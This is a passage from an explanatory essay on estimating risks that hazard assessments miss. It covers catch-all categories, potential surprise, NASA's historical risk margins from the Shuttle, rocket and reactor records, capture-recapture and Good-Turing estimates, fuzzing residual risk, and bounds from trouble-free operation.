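De Canson also denies that dividing a catch-all is fundamentally different from dividing a possibility that someone has already named. In the example of the shared power supply, an analyst who lists "release through overfilling" would treat a power cut as one version of it, while one who lists only "overfilling with independent failures of both safeguards" would have to put the power cut under "other".

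Suppose the assessor used the second description and reported 1 in a million for the four listed pathways and 5 in a million for everything else. The power supply adds 4 in a million, so when the team discovers it, the assessor can move that amount out of "everything else". The total stays at 6 in a million, with 1 in a million left for other omissions.

The discovery might also be evidence that the team searched badly. In that case, the assessor should leave more than 1 in a million for other omissions, and the total should rise. If the original allowance had been only 1 in a million, it could not have covered the power supply. An assessor can use De Canson's account to represent the change, but not to decide how much probability each part should have. Under that account, the assessor can report a number for the omitted risk if there is evidence to support one.

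### Reporting a range

When the evidence is too weak to support a single probability, an assessor can use a set of probabilities. De Canson thinks this approach deserves more attention. She notes that several critics of catch-alls already recommend it for other cases with little basis for a precise figure.

Suppose the assessor can't justify any particular value of the omitted risk between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 per year. Adding the modelled risk of 1 in a million gives a total between 1.1 in a million and about 1 in 10,000. The regulator's limit of 1 in 100,000 falls inside this range, so the evidence does not show whether the facility is safe enough. If better evidence narrowed the omitted risk to between 1 and 5 in a million, the total would lie between 2 and 6 in a million. The facility would then meet the limit whichever value in that range was right, so the assessor would not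 need to choose one.

The ends of the range need evidence too. A very wide range is easy to defend but useless, because almost any project's upper end would exceed the limit. If an assessor narrows the range without a reason, its endpoints are unacknowledged guesses.

*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, by Walker and Dietz, models people who think they may be unaware of something as having beliefs about how well or badly each option could turn out. They don't have to describe the unknown events. The assessor could, for instance, allow some chance that building the facility ends in disaster even if none of the four pathways occurs. Standard tools for analysing risk then apply, including those for uncertain probabilities. The assessor still has to decide how large that chance is.

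### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought probability was the wrong measure for such possibilities. Starting in the 1940s, he developed a theory in which people ask how surprised they would be, given how they see the world now, if an outcome happened. An outcome with no apparent obstacle scores zero, and one that seems impossible gets the highest score, which might be 10.

Unlike probabilities, these scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. Several rival outcomes can all score zero, and a person can add another outcome without changing the other scores. The facility's team might give a release caused by an earthquake a 7, a release caused by overfilling a 6, and "a release through something we haven't listed" a 3. When the team discovers the shared power supply, it can score that pathway without changing the others.

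Derbyshire argues that this solves a problem with probabilities. Suppose someone believes that an urn contains only red and black balls, and then draws a yellow one. If they gave yellow a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem can't raise it, so they have to start again with a new list. Including "other colours" from the start would avoid this, but they would have to decide how much probability to give it. If they give it too little, Derbyshire warns, later discoveries will take probability from outcomes already on the list, and policymakers may pay too little attention to serious outcomes among them.

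That danger seems small for rare accidents. At the facility, nearly all the probability is assigned to "no release this year". If the team discovers a pathway with a probability of 1 in 100,000, it can subtract that amount from "no release" and leave the other pathways unchanged. The objection is stronger when someone divides 100% among a few competing scenarios, such as forecasts of how an economy will develop.

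Another reason Shackle distrusted complete lists is that important decisions can create possibilities that did not exist before. Derbyshire applies this to risk analysis, since companies and regulators respond to what analysts report. If the regulator made the company build a second containment, workers might have to enter the space between the two walls to inspect them, and they could suffocate if gas leaked in. Even a careful search of the original design could not have found this hazard.

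The main weakness of potential surprise is that its scores can't be added. In Shackle's system, the score for "A or B" is the lower of the two scores. A thousand separate pathways that each score 8 therefore score 8 together, although their combined probability could be a thousand times that of any one pathway. This matters for omissions because a team may have missed many pathways that are individually unlikely. The scale is also subjective, and a one-in-a-million pathway might get the same score as a one-in-a-billion pathway.

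An assessor who uses potential surprise can therefore give a graded warning. If the team would be less surprised by an unlisted release than by any of the listed ones, it has good reason to search further before building. But a regulator can't compare a surprise score of 3 with a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year.

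## Correcting an estimate by the record of past systems

A regulator who needs a numerical risk estimate can check how accurate earlier ones were. If assessments of similar systems usually captured about a fifth of the risk, the full risk of a new system is probably about five times its modelled risk. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett developed a correction of this kind for NASA.

Benjamin and colleagues point out that NASA routinely required reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but not for calculated probabilities of disaster. Cost estimates had often been far too low. Adjusted for inflation, the Space Shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate and the Hubble Space Telescope 3.3 times. The optimism and complexity behind these overruns might make risk estimates too low as well. A wrong probability of disaster can go unnoticed for years, unlike an overrun, which becomes obvious while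 engineers are still building the system.

This method compares two risk estimates for an earlier system. The modelled risk reflects what engineers understood at the time, while the total risk also reflects what later accidents and flights revealed about the system as it was then. If the total is five times the modelled risk, the missing part is four times the modelled risk. The margin is an allowance for this missing part, which includes both omitted and underappreciated risk.

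### The Space Shuttle

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's Shuttle model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at different points in the programme. Benjamin and colleagues took these estimates as the total risk. To find the modelled risk, they asked what a detailed assessment would have given without the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. One of them replaced the probabilities for the two kinds of failure involved, solid rocket motor failures and failures caused by debris during ascent, with the values engineers assigned at the time of the study.

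The total risk was about 5 times the modelled risk just before the 25th Space Shuttle flight, which ended in the loss of Challenger in 1986, and about 3 times the modelled risk before the 87th.

Nobody had made a detailed assessment before 1986, so the factor of 5 compares two results from a model. Engineers' actual predictions varied much more. In 1982, consultants used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later, other consultants relied more on failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. According to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, a 2026 article on Space.com, NASA's Inspector General reports that Shuttle managers thought the risk was 1 in 100 and learned years later that it had been 1 in 10 on the early flights. Compared with 1 in 10, the 1983 estimate was too low by a factor of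 3.5 and the 1982 estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The later figure could be wrong too. If each of the first 24 flights had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, NASA had an 8% chance of completing them all safely. It did, which may have been luck but is some reason to suspect that the true risk was lower.

### Nineteen launch systems

Rockets provide many more failures to study. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of them had made at least five launches, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up those systems' first five failed (28%). About 7% of all 3,665 launches by the 19 systems failed. The Atlas rocket and the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya family each failed in three of their first five launches, while the Shuttle and the Ukrainian Zenit had no failures in their first five.

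This fourfold difference is only indirect evidence of how much an assessment would have missed, because most of these programmes never had a probabilistic risk assessment and rockets also become more reliable through better technology. For other equipment, Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of 2 to better technology. This reduces the ratio of early to mature failure rates from up to 6 to about 3 for some army systems, and from up to 12 to about 6 for some hydro-mechanical devices. The same allowance would reduce the rockets' factor of 4 to 2.

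The 7% figure also depends heavily on Soyuz and Molniya, which accounted for 43% of the launches. If each of the 15 systems counts equally, the overall failure rate is about 12%, and the rate for the first five launches is a little more than twice that. But this average gives a lot of weight to systems that had flown only a few times by 1999 and were not yet mature.

Benjamin and colleagues then compared total early risk with known risk for three rocket families. They based each early failure rate on the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas had its tenth failure on its 19th flight, which gives a rate of 53%. They estimated that total early risk was about 10 times the known risk for Soyuz and Molniya, about 3 times for Atlas and roughly equal for Delta. Soviet engineers had worked under extreme time pressure, while Delta's designers had started from the older Thor rocket,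 which failed in 5 of 10 launches in its first year, and had replaced its unreliable parts. Other analysts applied different methods to the same data and found both higher and lower early failure rates.

### Core melts in nuclear reactors

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in which a core melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, 4 times the rate of 1 in 20,000 that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted for American reactors. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the same comparison at that point would have given a ratio of 10.

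Three accidents are too few to establish the ratio. A standard 95% confidence interval for the accident rate gives a ratio from about 0.8 to 12, so the record is compatible with the study having been right. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single event started it. Counting its three melted cores separately gives one core melt per 3,000 reactor-years and a ratio of almost 7. Another 5,000 reactor-years without a core melt would lower the ratio from 4 to 3. The comparison also applies a prediction for American plants to the whole world, including Chernobyl's Soviet design.

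Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. The Reactor Safety Study had not allowed for the poor control room instruments at Three Mile Island, and the operators' actions at Chernobyl were beyond the scope of existing analyses. By this classification, known risks caused one core melt in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. But Benjamin and colleagues concede that others would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk, and the evidence about TEPCO's tsunami calculations supports that view. With so few accidents, the result depends on how a single one is classified.

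### NASA's table of margins

Benjamin and colleagues used these comparisons to suggest margins for new systems. The table's last column applies each margin to a case where NASA would accept a total risk of 1 in 500.

| Margin, as a multiple of modelled risk | Conditions | Main evidence | Highest modelled risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or other cycles of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights | 1 in 500 |
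| About 1 | New system; at most mild time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new or overstretched technology and no tight coupling | Delta's first 75 flights | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 2 | New system; at least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least as important as safety; fairly hierarchical management; significantly new or overstretched technology, or tight coupling | Atlas's first 75 flights | 1 in 1,500 |
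| About 2 | New system; significant time pressure; new or overstretched technology, or tight coupling; but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle's first 75 flights, if the improvements made after Columbia had been in place | 1 in 1,500 |
| About 4 | New system; significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least as important as safety; fairly hierarchical management; new or overstretched technology, or tight coupling | Shuttle's first 75 flights, with weaker support from reactors and studies of human error | 1 in 2,500 |
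| Up to 9 | New system; extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management; new technology, or technology stretched well beyond experience | Soyuz/Molniya's first 75 flights | 1 in 5,000 |

If M is the modelled risk, k the margin and L the accepted limit, then M + kM can be no higher than L, so

M ≤ L / (1 + k).

With a margin of 4 and a limit of 1 in 500, the modelled risk must be below 1 in 2,500. The other four-fifths of the limit covers risks that the model leaves out or understates. A design with a modelled risk of 1 in 1,000, half the limit, has a corrected risk of 1 in 200, which is above the limit.

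Benjamin and colleagues recommend these margins only when a full assessment has produced a modelled risk in line with those of similar, well-tested systems, and they do not intend the margins as fixed rules. If analysts have knowingly left out an important source of risk, they should add it to the model instead of relying on the margin to cover it.

The conditions leave a lot to judgement. The Atlas row and the row for a margin of 4 differ mainly in whether time pressure is "moderate" or "significant", yet that choice determines whether a modelled risk of 1 in 2,000 is acceptable. A company that wants approval therefore has a reason to describe its time pressure as moderate. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) partly guards against this by having the organisation above the builder set the margin and defend it.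 The builder has to show that its modelled risk is within the limit.

### NASA's current guidance

NASA still recommends the correction. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a complex mission with very new technology and a modelled 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew. It suggests that other risks may be up to four times as large as the modelled risk, which would bring the total to as much as 5 in 100.

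An appendix applies the same factor of 5 to a new system whose developers are under significant time pressure but put safety ahead of cost and have an inclusive management structure. The earlier table gives such a system a margin of about 2, which would make the total 3 in 100. The handbook presents its figure as a supposition, but a decision with a limit of 4 in 100 would depend on which number the agency used.

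The handbook also encourages organisations to estimate margins from warning signs in their own records. Data from robotic space missions, for example, show that failed or impaired projects tended to have too little money for their complexity. A new mission with the same mismatch may carry extra risk even if nobody can say what accident it might cause. Other signs include schedule pressure, new technology and poor management. Dezfuli and colleagues warn that such correlations can have considerable scatter.

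NASA managers can be reluctant to give a number. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the agency estimated a 1 in 125 chance of losing the Orion spacecraft. Adding a margin of 4 times that estimate would have raised it to 1 in 25. But managers declined to give a figure for the crewed Artemis II mission, as Wattles reported in *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment* (2026). John Honeycutt, who chaired its management team, doubted that anyone understood what such numbers meant in reality.

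The crew made the flight in April 2026 (Howell, 2026). One success hardly tests the estimate, because a flight has a 99% chance of success if the risk of losing the spacecraft is 1 in 125, and a 96% chance if the risk is 1 in 25.

### How the excess falls with operation

A new system should have fewer hidden faults as engineers find and correct them. NASA therefore sets a threshold for the highest risk it will accept at the start and a stricter goal for the long term. The margin for hidden faults shrinks over that period.

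Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of the Shuttle and the three rocket families halved about every 40 flights. If known risk stayed constant, a system whose total risk started at five times its known risk would reach the known level after about 90 flights at that rate. A system that started at ten times would need about 130 flights, close to the 125 required in the table for a margin of zero.

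Hamlin's results do not support such a smooth decline for the Shuttle. Its risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps. The redesign after Challenger reduced the total by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia by about 35%. Between the two accidents, in the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this raised the total risk by about 80%.

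The excess therefore falls when people discover faults, and uneventful flights may not reveal them. Rocket engineers learned from hundreds of failures, but the operators of the toxic gas facility cannot plan to learn from disasters that kill thousands of people. They would have to learn from small leaks, tests and near-accidents. NASA learned in this way from Artemis I, when the spacecraft survived but its heat shield came back with cracks and missing pieces. NASA spent more than a year finding out why, then changed the return path for Artemis II, though some critics thought this inadequate.

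Discovering a new pathway to harm can raise the modelled risk even though the system has not become more dangerous. Dezfuli and colleagues (2014) describe a case where such discoveries push the modelled risk above its limit, and engineers then have to reduce it. It would be a mistake to lower the margin each year simply because nothing has gone wrong.

### Whether the ratio measures missed pathways

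Benjamin and colleagues attribute both Shuttle losses to underappreciated risks, not unknown ones. Before the Challenger accident, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the rocket motors could fail in the cold. Before the Columbia accident, they knew that foam could damage the vehicle. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well and partly because nobody had properly tested their models. The Shuttle's factor of 5 is therefore poor evidence of how much risk comes from pathways that nobody has identified.

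Massie and Morris, in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, treat the Columbia foam strike as an "unknown unknown", because the impact was outside the range that NASA's models could handle and experts did not think a hole in the wing was credible. The strike can also be described as an identified hazard, because engineers had identified foam strikes, although not one of that force.

The Apollo 1 fire, which Massie and Morris also discuss, is closer to a missed pathway. The astronaut Frank Borman told a Senate inquiry that NASA had studied fires in flight and planned to put them out by venting the cabin into space. But nobody had classified the ground test in which the fire broke out as hazardous, although the cabin was full of pure oxygen.

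Hindsight affects the ratios as well. To calculate the Shuttle's modelled risk, Benjamin and colleagues had to decide what a hypothetical assessment in the 1980s would have concluded. If analysts at the time would have taken the cold seals more seriously than Benjamin and colleagues assumed, the ratio should be lower. The total risk includes only the dangers that engineers had recognised by the time of the study, so the ratio should be higher if the Shuttle retired with an undiscovered fault.

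The choice of systems probably biases the ratio upwards. An accident reveals how much an assessment missed, so systems that had accidents are easier to study. If an assessment missed just as much but the system was lucky, the ratio would appear to be 1, just as it would for an accurate assessment. Benjamin and colleagues did include Delta, with a ratio of about 1, but their detailed comparisons cover only a handful of systems. They acknowledge that most of the data come from spaceflight.

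The evidence from past systems makes it hard to defend a margin of zero for a complex new system. It gives little support for choosing 4 over 2 or 8, especially for a chemical plant. The gas facility's owner would also struggle to convert 125 flights into years of storage.

### Unknown causes inside the model

In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) proposed adding unknown causes to the fault tree as "undeveloped events", because a single margin for a whole spacecraft does not show where the missing risk might be. The analyst joins an undeveloped event to the listed causes with an OR gate, meaning that any one of them can make the system fail, and can do the same for each subsystem. A novel engine might then get a larger allowance for unknown causes than a familiar fuel pump.

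Analysts normally calculate the probability of a failure from its component parts, but an unknown cause has no listed parts. Everett and Dezfuli work backwards instead, from the failure record of similar systems. They note that the failure rates of launch vehicles have never fallen much below 1 in 200, so engineers can reasonably doubt that a new one will do better than 1 in 500, whatever its model shows. Let T be the total probability of failure suggested by such evidence. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

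T = M + U − MU,

and therefore

U = (T − M) / (1 − M).

Subtracting the product MU avoids double counting cases in which both kinds of cause occur. The product is negligible when the probabilities are small. If the modelled risk is 10% and the total risk is 30%, unknown causes have a probability of 22%. Everett and Dezfuli used ranges of values for both inputs, assumed that high values of one go with high values of the other, and obtained an average of 23%.

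In this method, a successful test can lower the probability of unknown causes, whereas it has little or no effect on an ordinary assessment. A careless search also can't make the system look safer. If the team in the example had found half as much risk and reported 5%, the probability of unknown causes would rise to 26% and the total risk would stay at 30%.

That holds only while T stays fixed. Everett and Dezfuli also let analysts revise T in light of the model's result, which requires an estimate of completeness, the share of the total risk that the assessment found. Their example uses an average completeness of 30%, which means the total risk is about 3.3 times the modelled risk. But completeness is the quantity in doubt, so analysts would need a record like NASA's to justify that figure.

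The independence assumption is also open to question. Everett and Dezfuli think it is reasonable because engineers have already investigated the known causes and their effects, but they admit that bad safety management could make both known and unknown failures more likely. The method also requires similar systems, and the gas facility is the first of its type.

### Multiplying or adding

NASA's margins multiply the modelled risk, while the formula from *Probing the Improbable* adds a separate amount to it. The two corrections give similar results for the facility. A margin of 4 raises the estimate from 1 in a million to 5 in a million, and adding the omitted risk of 5 in a million from the earlier example raises it to 6 in a million. Both are below the regulator's limit of 10 in a million.

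Multiplying the estimate and adding an omitted risk give very different results when the modelled risk is very low. If an assessment of another system gives one in a billion, multiplying by 5 gives 5 in a billion. Adding the same omitted risk gives about 5 in a million, which is a thousand times higher.

Benjamin and colleagues argue for multiplying because many safety measures reduce both modelled and omitted risks. After Columbia, astronauts inspected the Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, and the same inspection could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. The clearer control room instruments that reactors received after Three Mile Island help operators with many kinds of accident. Suppose the gas facility adds a second containment that stops nine releases in ten, whatever their cause. The modelled risk falls from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, and the omitted risk falls from 5 in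 a million to 5 in 10 million, so the ratio between them stays the same.

But Benjamin and colleagues accept that this does not work for narrow fixes. Suppose the company instead makes each of the four listed pathways ten times less likely, with better alarms, thicker steel, a safer crane and stronger foundations. If these changes do not affect the pathways the team missed, the omitted risk stays at 5 in a million and the total is 5.1 in a million. Multiplying the new modelled risk by 5 would give 0.5 in a million, about ten times too low.

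Multiplying the modelled risk by 5 also rewards a poor search for hazards. Each pathway that a team overlooks lowers the modelled risk, which also lowers the allowance for risks the model leaves out. NASA's requirement that the modelled risk be in line with that of similar systems guards against this, but only where similar systems exist.

The historical record does not support using a factor of 5 on an estimate of one in a billion. The lowest modelled risk in NASA's main comparisons is the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The early Shuttle predictions also suggest that lower estimates need larger factors, since the 1983 figure had to be multiplied by 3.5 and the lowest 1982 figure by 1,000. One would expect this if the estimates had left out roughly the same amount of risk. But these predictions cover only one system, and the 1982 figures came from judgement, not from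 the kind of full assessment that NASA's margins assume.

An assessor could use both corrections, because they address different errors. Multiplying corrects for underappreciated pathways, which are already in the sum but with probabilities that are too low. Missed pathways have no entry to multiply, so their risk has to be added. If the team estimated the risk from the facility's listed pathways at 1 in a million, but the true figure is twice that and the omitted pathways add 5 in a million, the total is 7 in a million.

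The added amount still needs its own evidence, so an assessor should not simply copy 5 in a million from one system to another. The amount depends partly on why the modelled risk is so low. If a figure of one in a billion assumes that several safeguards fail independently, the omitted risk could be much larger than if the figure comes from a physical limit on every pathway.

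## Estimating what a search has missed from what it found

The facility is the first of its type, so its assessor has no record of similar systems to consult. But the search for hazards itself provides some evidence of what it missed. If two teams work separately and produce nearly the same list, there are probably fewer pathways left to find than if their lists have little in common.

### Overlap between two teams

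Suppose one team finds 40 pathways at the facility and a second team finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the pathways, its 30 are 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, if two teams find n₁ and n₂ pathways and share m of them, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

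Together the teams found 46 different pathways (40 + 30 − 24), so about 4 remain.

This method, called capture–recapture, comes from biology. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, a paper from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 to count waterfowl. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch carry a mark.

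The estimate of 4 missing pathways is quite sensitive to chance. It would have been 8 if the teams had happened to share 21 pathways, and about 1 if they had shared 27.

A more serious problem is that the formula works only if the second team is equally likely to find a pathway whether or not the first team found it. Teams with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose the facility has 60 pathways. Two independent teams that found 40 and 30 of them would have about 20 in common. If similar training raised the overlap to 24, the teams would have found 46 different pathways, and the assessor would estimate that 4 were missing when 14 were. If there were another 50 pathways that neither team could recognise, the counts and the estimate would not change. None of the eight Indonesian HAZOP teams recorded corrosion, so comparing their lists could not have revealed that it was missing.

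Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one team concentrated on equipment and the other on operating procedures, they might find only 12 pathways in common. The formula would then give a total of 100, which could be far too high.

### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on documents with a known number of defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from NASA software professionals who had each searched requirements documents on their own. One document, for a cash machine, was 17 pages long and contained 29 defects. For each document, Briand and colleagues formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the actual number of defects.

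The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best versions had a median error of 5–16%. These versions account for some defects being harder to find than others, which mattered more than differences in inspectors' ability. Briand and colleagues caution that differences in ability might matter more outside a mature organisation like NASA, such as in companies that use inspections to train junior engineers.

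An error of 5–16% of the total can be larger than the estimated number of missing pathways. If the facility has 50 pathways, a 10% error is 5 pathways, while the assessor thinks 4 are missing.

Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which uses the number of defects that only one or a few inspectors found. With two teams, its simplest form takes the number of items found and adds half the number that only one team found. At the facility, 22 pathways appear on only one list, so the estimated total is 46 + 11 = 57, with 11 missing instead of 4. Two reasonable formulas give very different estimates from the same lists, which fits the finding that two searches are too few.

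*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and proposed correcting it with a factor based on experience. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reported that most evaluations favoured the jackknife version, but that the field still needed experience of applying the method in practice. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) developed a version for inspectors whose findings are correlated. No version can count the defects that every inspector is bound to miss.

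A normal HAZOP produces one worksheet from a group discussion, so there is no overlap to measure. A company is unlikely to pay for four complete HAZOPs, but it could ask the members of one team to write their own lists of hazards before they meet.

### Kinds of event seen only once

Another method uses a record of events instead of lists from several teams. Suppose the staff of existing gas stores have reported 200 near-accidents, and the assessor sorts them by cause. Of these reports, 195 have a cause that appears at least twice, and 5 have a cause that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will have a new cause is

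f₁ / n = 5 / 200 = 2.5%,

where f₁ is the number of causes seen exactly once and n is the number of reports.

To see why this works, suppose we take one of the 200 reports at random and check whether its cause appears among the other 199. For 5 of the 200 it does not, so a report that arrives after 199 others has about a 2.5% chance of having a new cause. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the approach while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

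The estimate f₁/n is slightly too high on average. If p is the probability that a report has a particular cause, the average value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all causes. The average chance that the next report has a new cause is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is a little smaller.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate to companies deciding whether to release software. The estimate is at least as high as the true probability only on average, although they call it an upper bound. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples. After 100 reports, it was at least as high in 89% of samples.

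Two hundred reports is also a small sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate can be as high as about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of reports. For 200 reports, that means a typical error of 5.5 percentage points, more than twice the estimate itself. The error is often much smaller.

The 2.5% is a probability per report. If staff report 20 near-accidents a year, they can expect a new cause about once every two years. The assessor still doesn't know how likely a new cause is to lead to a large release, so 2.5% can't simply replace U in the risk estimate.

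### Species statistics in software testing

Ecologists use similar methods to estimate how many species they have not yet seen in a forest. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to fuzzing, in which one program tests another by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. He treated each input as an animal and the path it takes through the tested program's code as its species.

In one example, Böhme tested an image-processing library with a fuzzer. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and no crashes. Of those paths, 447 had been followed by exactly one input, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, after 124.8 million inputs, there were only 95 such paths, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Since a new fault usually requires a new path,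 Böhme treats these figures as upper bounds on the chance that the next input reveals a fault.

Estimating the total number of paths proved harder. Böhme used an ecological formula, Chao1, which also takes account of f₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice. For large samples, it is

estimated total = paths found + f₁² / (2f₂).

At 12 hours, with 70 paths seen twice, this gives 4,944 + 447² / 140, or about 6,370. At 24 hours, the estimate was only about 5,200, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week. The estimate was therefore too low at 24 hours, when the display showed the search as 98% complete, and probably too high at 12 hours. In Böhme's wider test, which totaled 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the errors were reasonably small overall.

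Researchers have since found errors in both directions. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and generate similar ones, so they become better at finding a given fault as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimates of residual risk are substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who stops testing when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need a test orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

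For fuzzers that do not adapt in this way, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found that the Good–Turing estimate can be much too high, because one input often runs many pieces of code and some pieces always run together. In the paper's example, the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen only once rises from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one piece seen only once. There are 3, so the estimate is 3%.

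Lee and Böhme tested this correction on eight programs and report a median error one-fifth that of the ordinary estimate. For the SQLite database, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The corrected estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later, while the ordinary estimate had not reached it after 24 hours in any of 20 runs. But most new code contains no fault, and in four programs their estimate was still, on average, roughly 40 to 350 times the measured chance of finding a bug.

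The correction also matters for accident reports. If a single storm causes three unusual failures at one gas store, the assessor should count one event that revealed something new, not three. Adaptive searching is harder to correct for. A HAZOP team works through the plant in order and follows up whatever looks worrying, so its findings are not a random sample. If the team finds nothing new in its last hour, it may just have reached a simple section of pipe.

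### Trouble-free operation

The company may have no near-accidents to classify because nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule from the statistician James Hanley to surgeons in this position. If an event has not happened in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can conclude that the risk of death is probably no higher than 1%, but not that the operation is safe.

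The 3 comes from asking how high the risk p could be before a clean record became surprising. The probability of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3,

and since ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

An assessor therefore needs about three million trials without an event to bound a risk at one in a million. If 500 gas facilities ran for 40 years without a large release, the upper bound from those 20,000 facility-years would be 1.5 in 10,000 per year, which is 15 times the regulator's limit. The Space Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the loss of Challenger were compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight.

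The rule is useful for estimating omissions because it doesn't require knowing how many pathways there are or how similar the review teams were. A facility that has had no large release has had none through any pathway, listed or not, so the bound applies to M and U together.

Adding these bounds together can overstate the combined risk. Suppose that ten kinds of accident have never happened in 300 trials. Adding ten bounds of 1% gives 10%, but none of the ten kinds happened in those 300 trials, so the bound on their combined probability is still 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such pessimistic bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

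An assessor who wants an estimate instead of a bound can use Bayes' theorem, but must choose a starting distribution for the risk. If every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, the average risk after 300 trouble-free trials is 1 in 302. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice when little is known, gives 1 in 602. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that assessors should use what they already know about the risk because such choices can conflict.

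### Why rare and severe pathways are the hardest to sample

If a search consists of k independent tests, and each has a chance q of exposing a pathway, the probability that all of them miss it is (1 − q)ᵏ. A hundred tests have about a 0.6% chance of missing a pathway with a q of 5%, and about a 99% chance of missing one with a q of 1 in 10,000.

Counting the undiscovered pathways gives each the same weight. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) instead weights each by its severity w, so the expected total severity left undiscovered is the sum of w(1 − q)ᵏ over all pathways. If the common pathway in the example would injure one person and the rare one would kill a thousand, the rare one accounts for almost all of the sum. This is a better measure than a count, but it requires a w and a q for every pathway, so it is more useful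 for planning tests of known dangers than for estimating the danger from unknown ones.

The Good–Turing estimate has a related weakness. It would be zero if every cause in the 200 reports had appeared at least twice, yet a cause responsible for 1 report in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing among 200 reports. Lee and Böhme avoid an estimate of zero by setting f₁ to at least 1, which would make the estimate 0.5% here.

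How rare a defect is also depends on who is sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's estimate describes the inputs a machine generates, whereas a company wants to know what its customers will encounter. Ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. A fuzzer also can't find bugs in code it can't reach, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage*. Likewise, a team with only the drawings can't find a valve that workers installed backwards.

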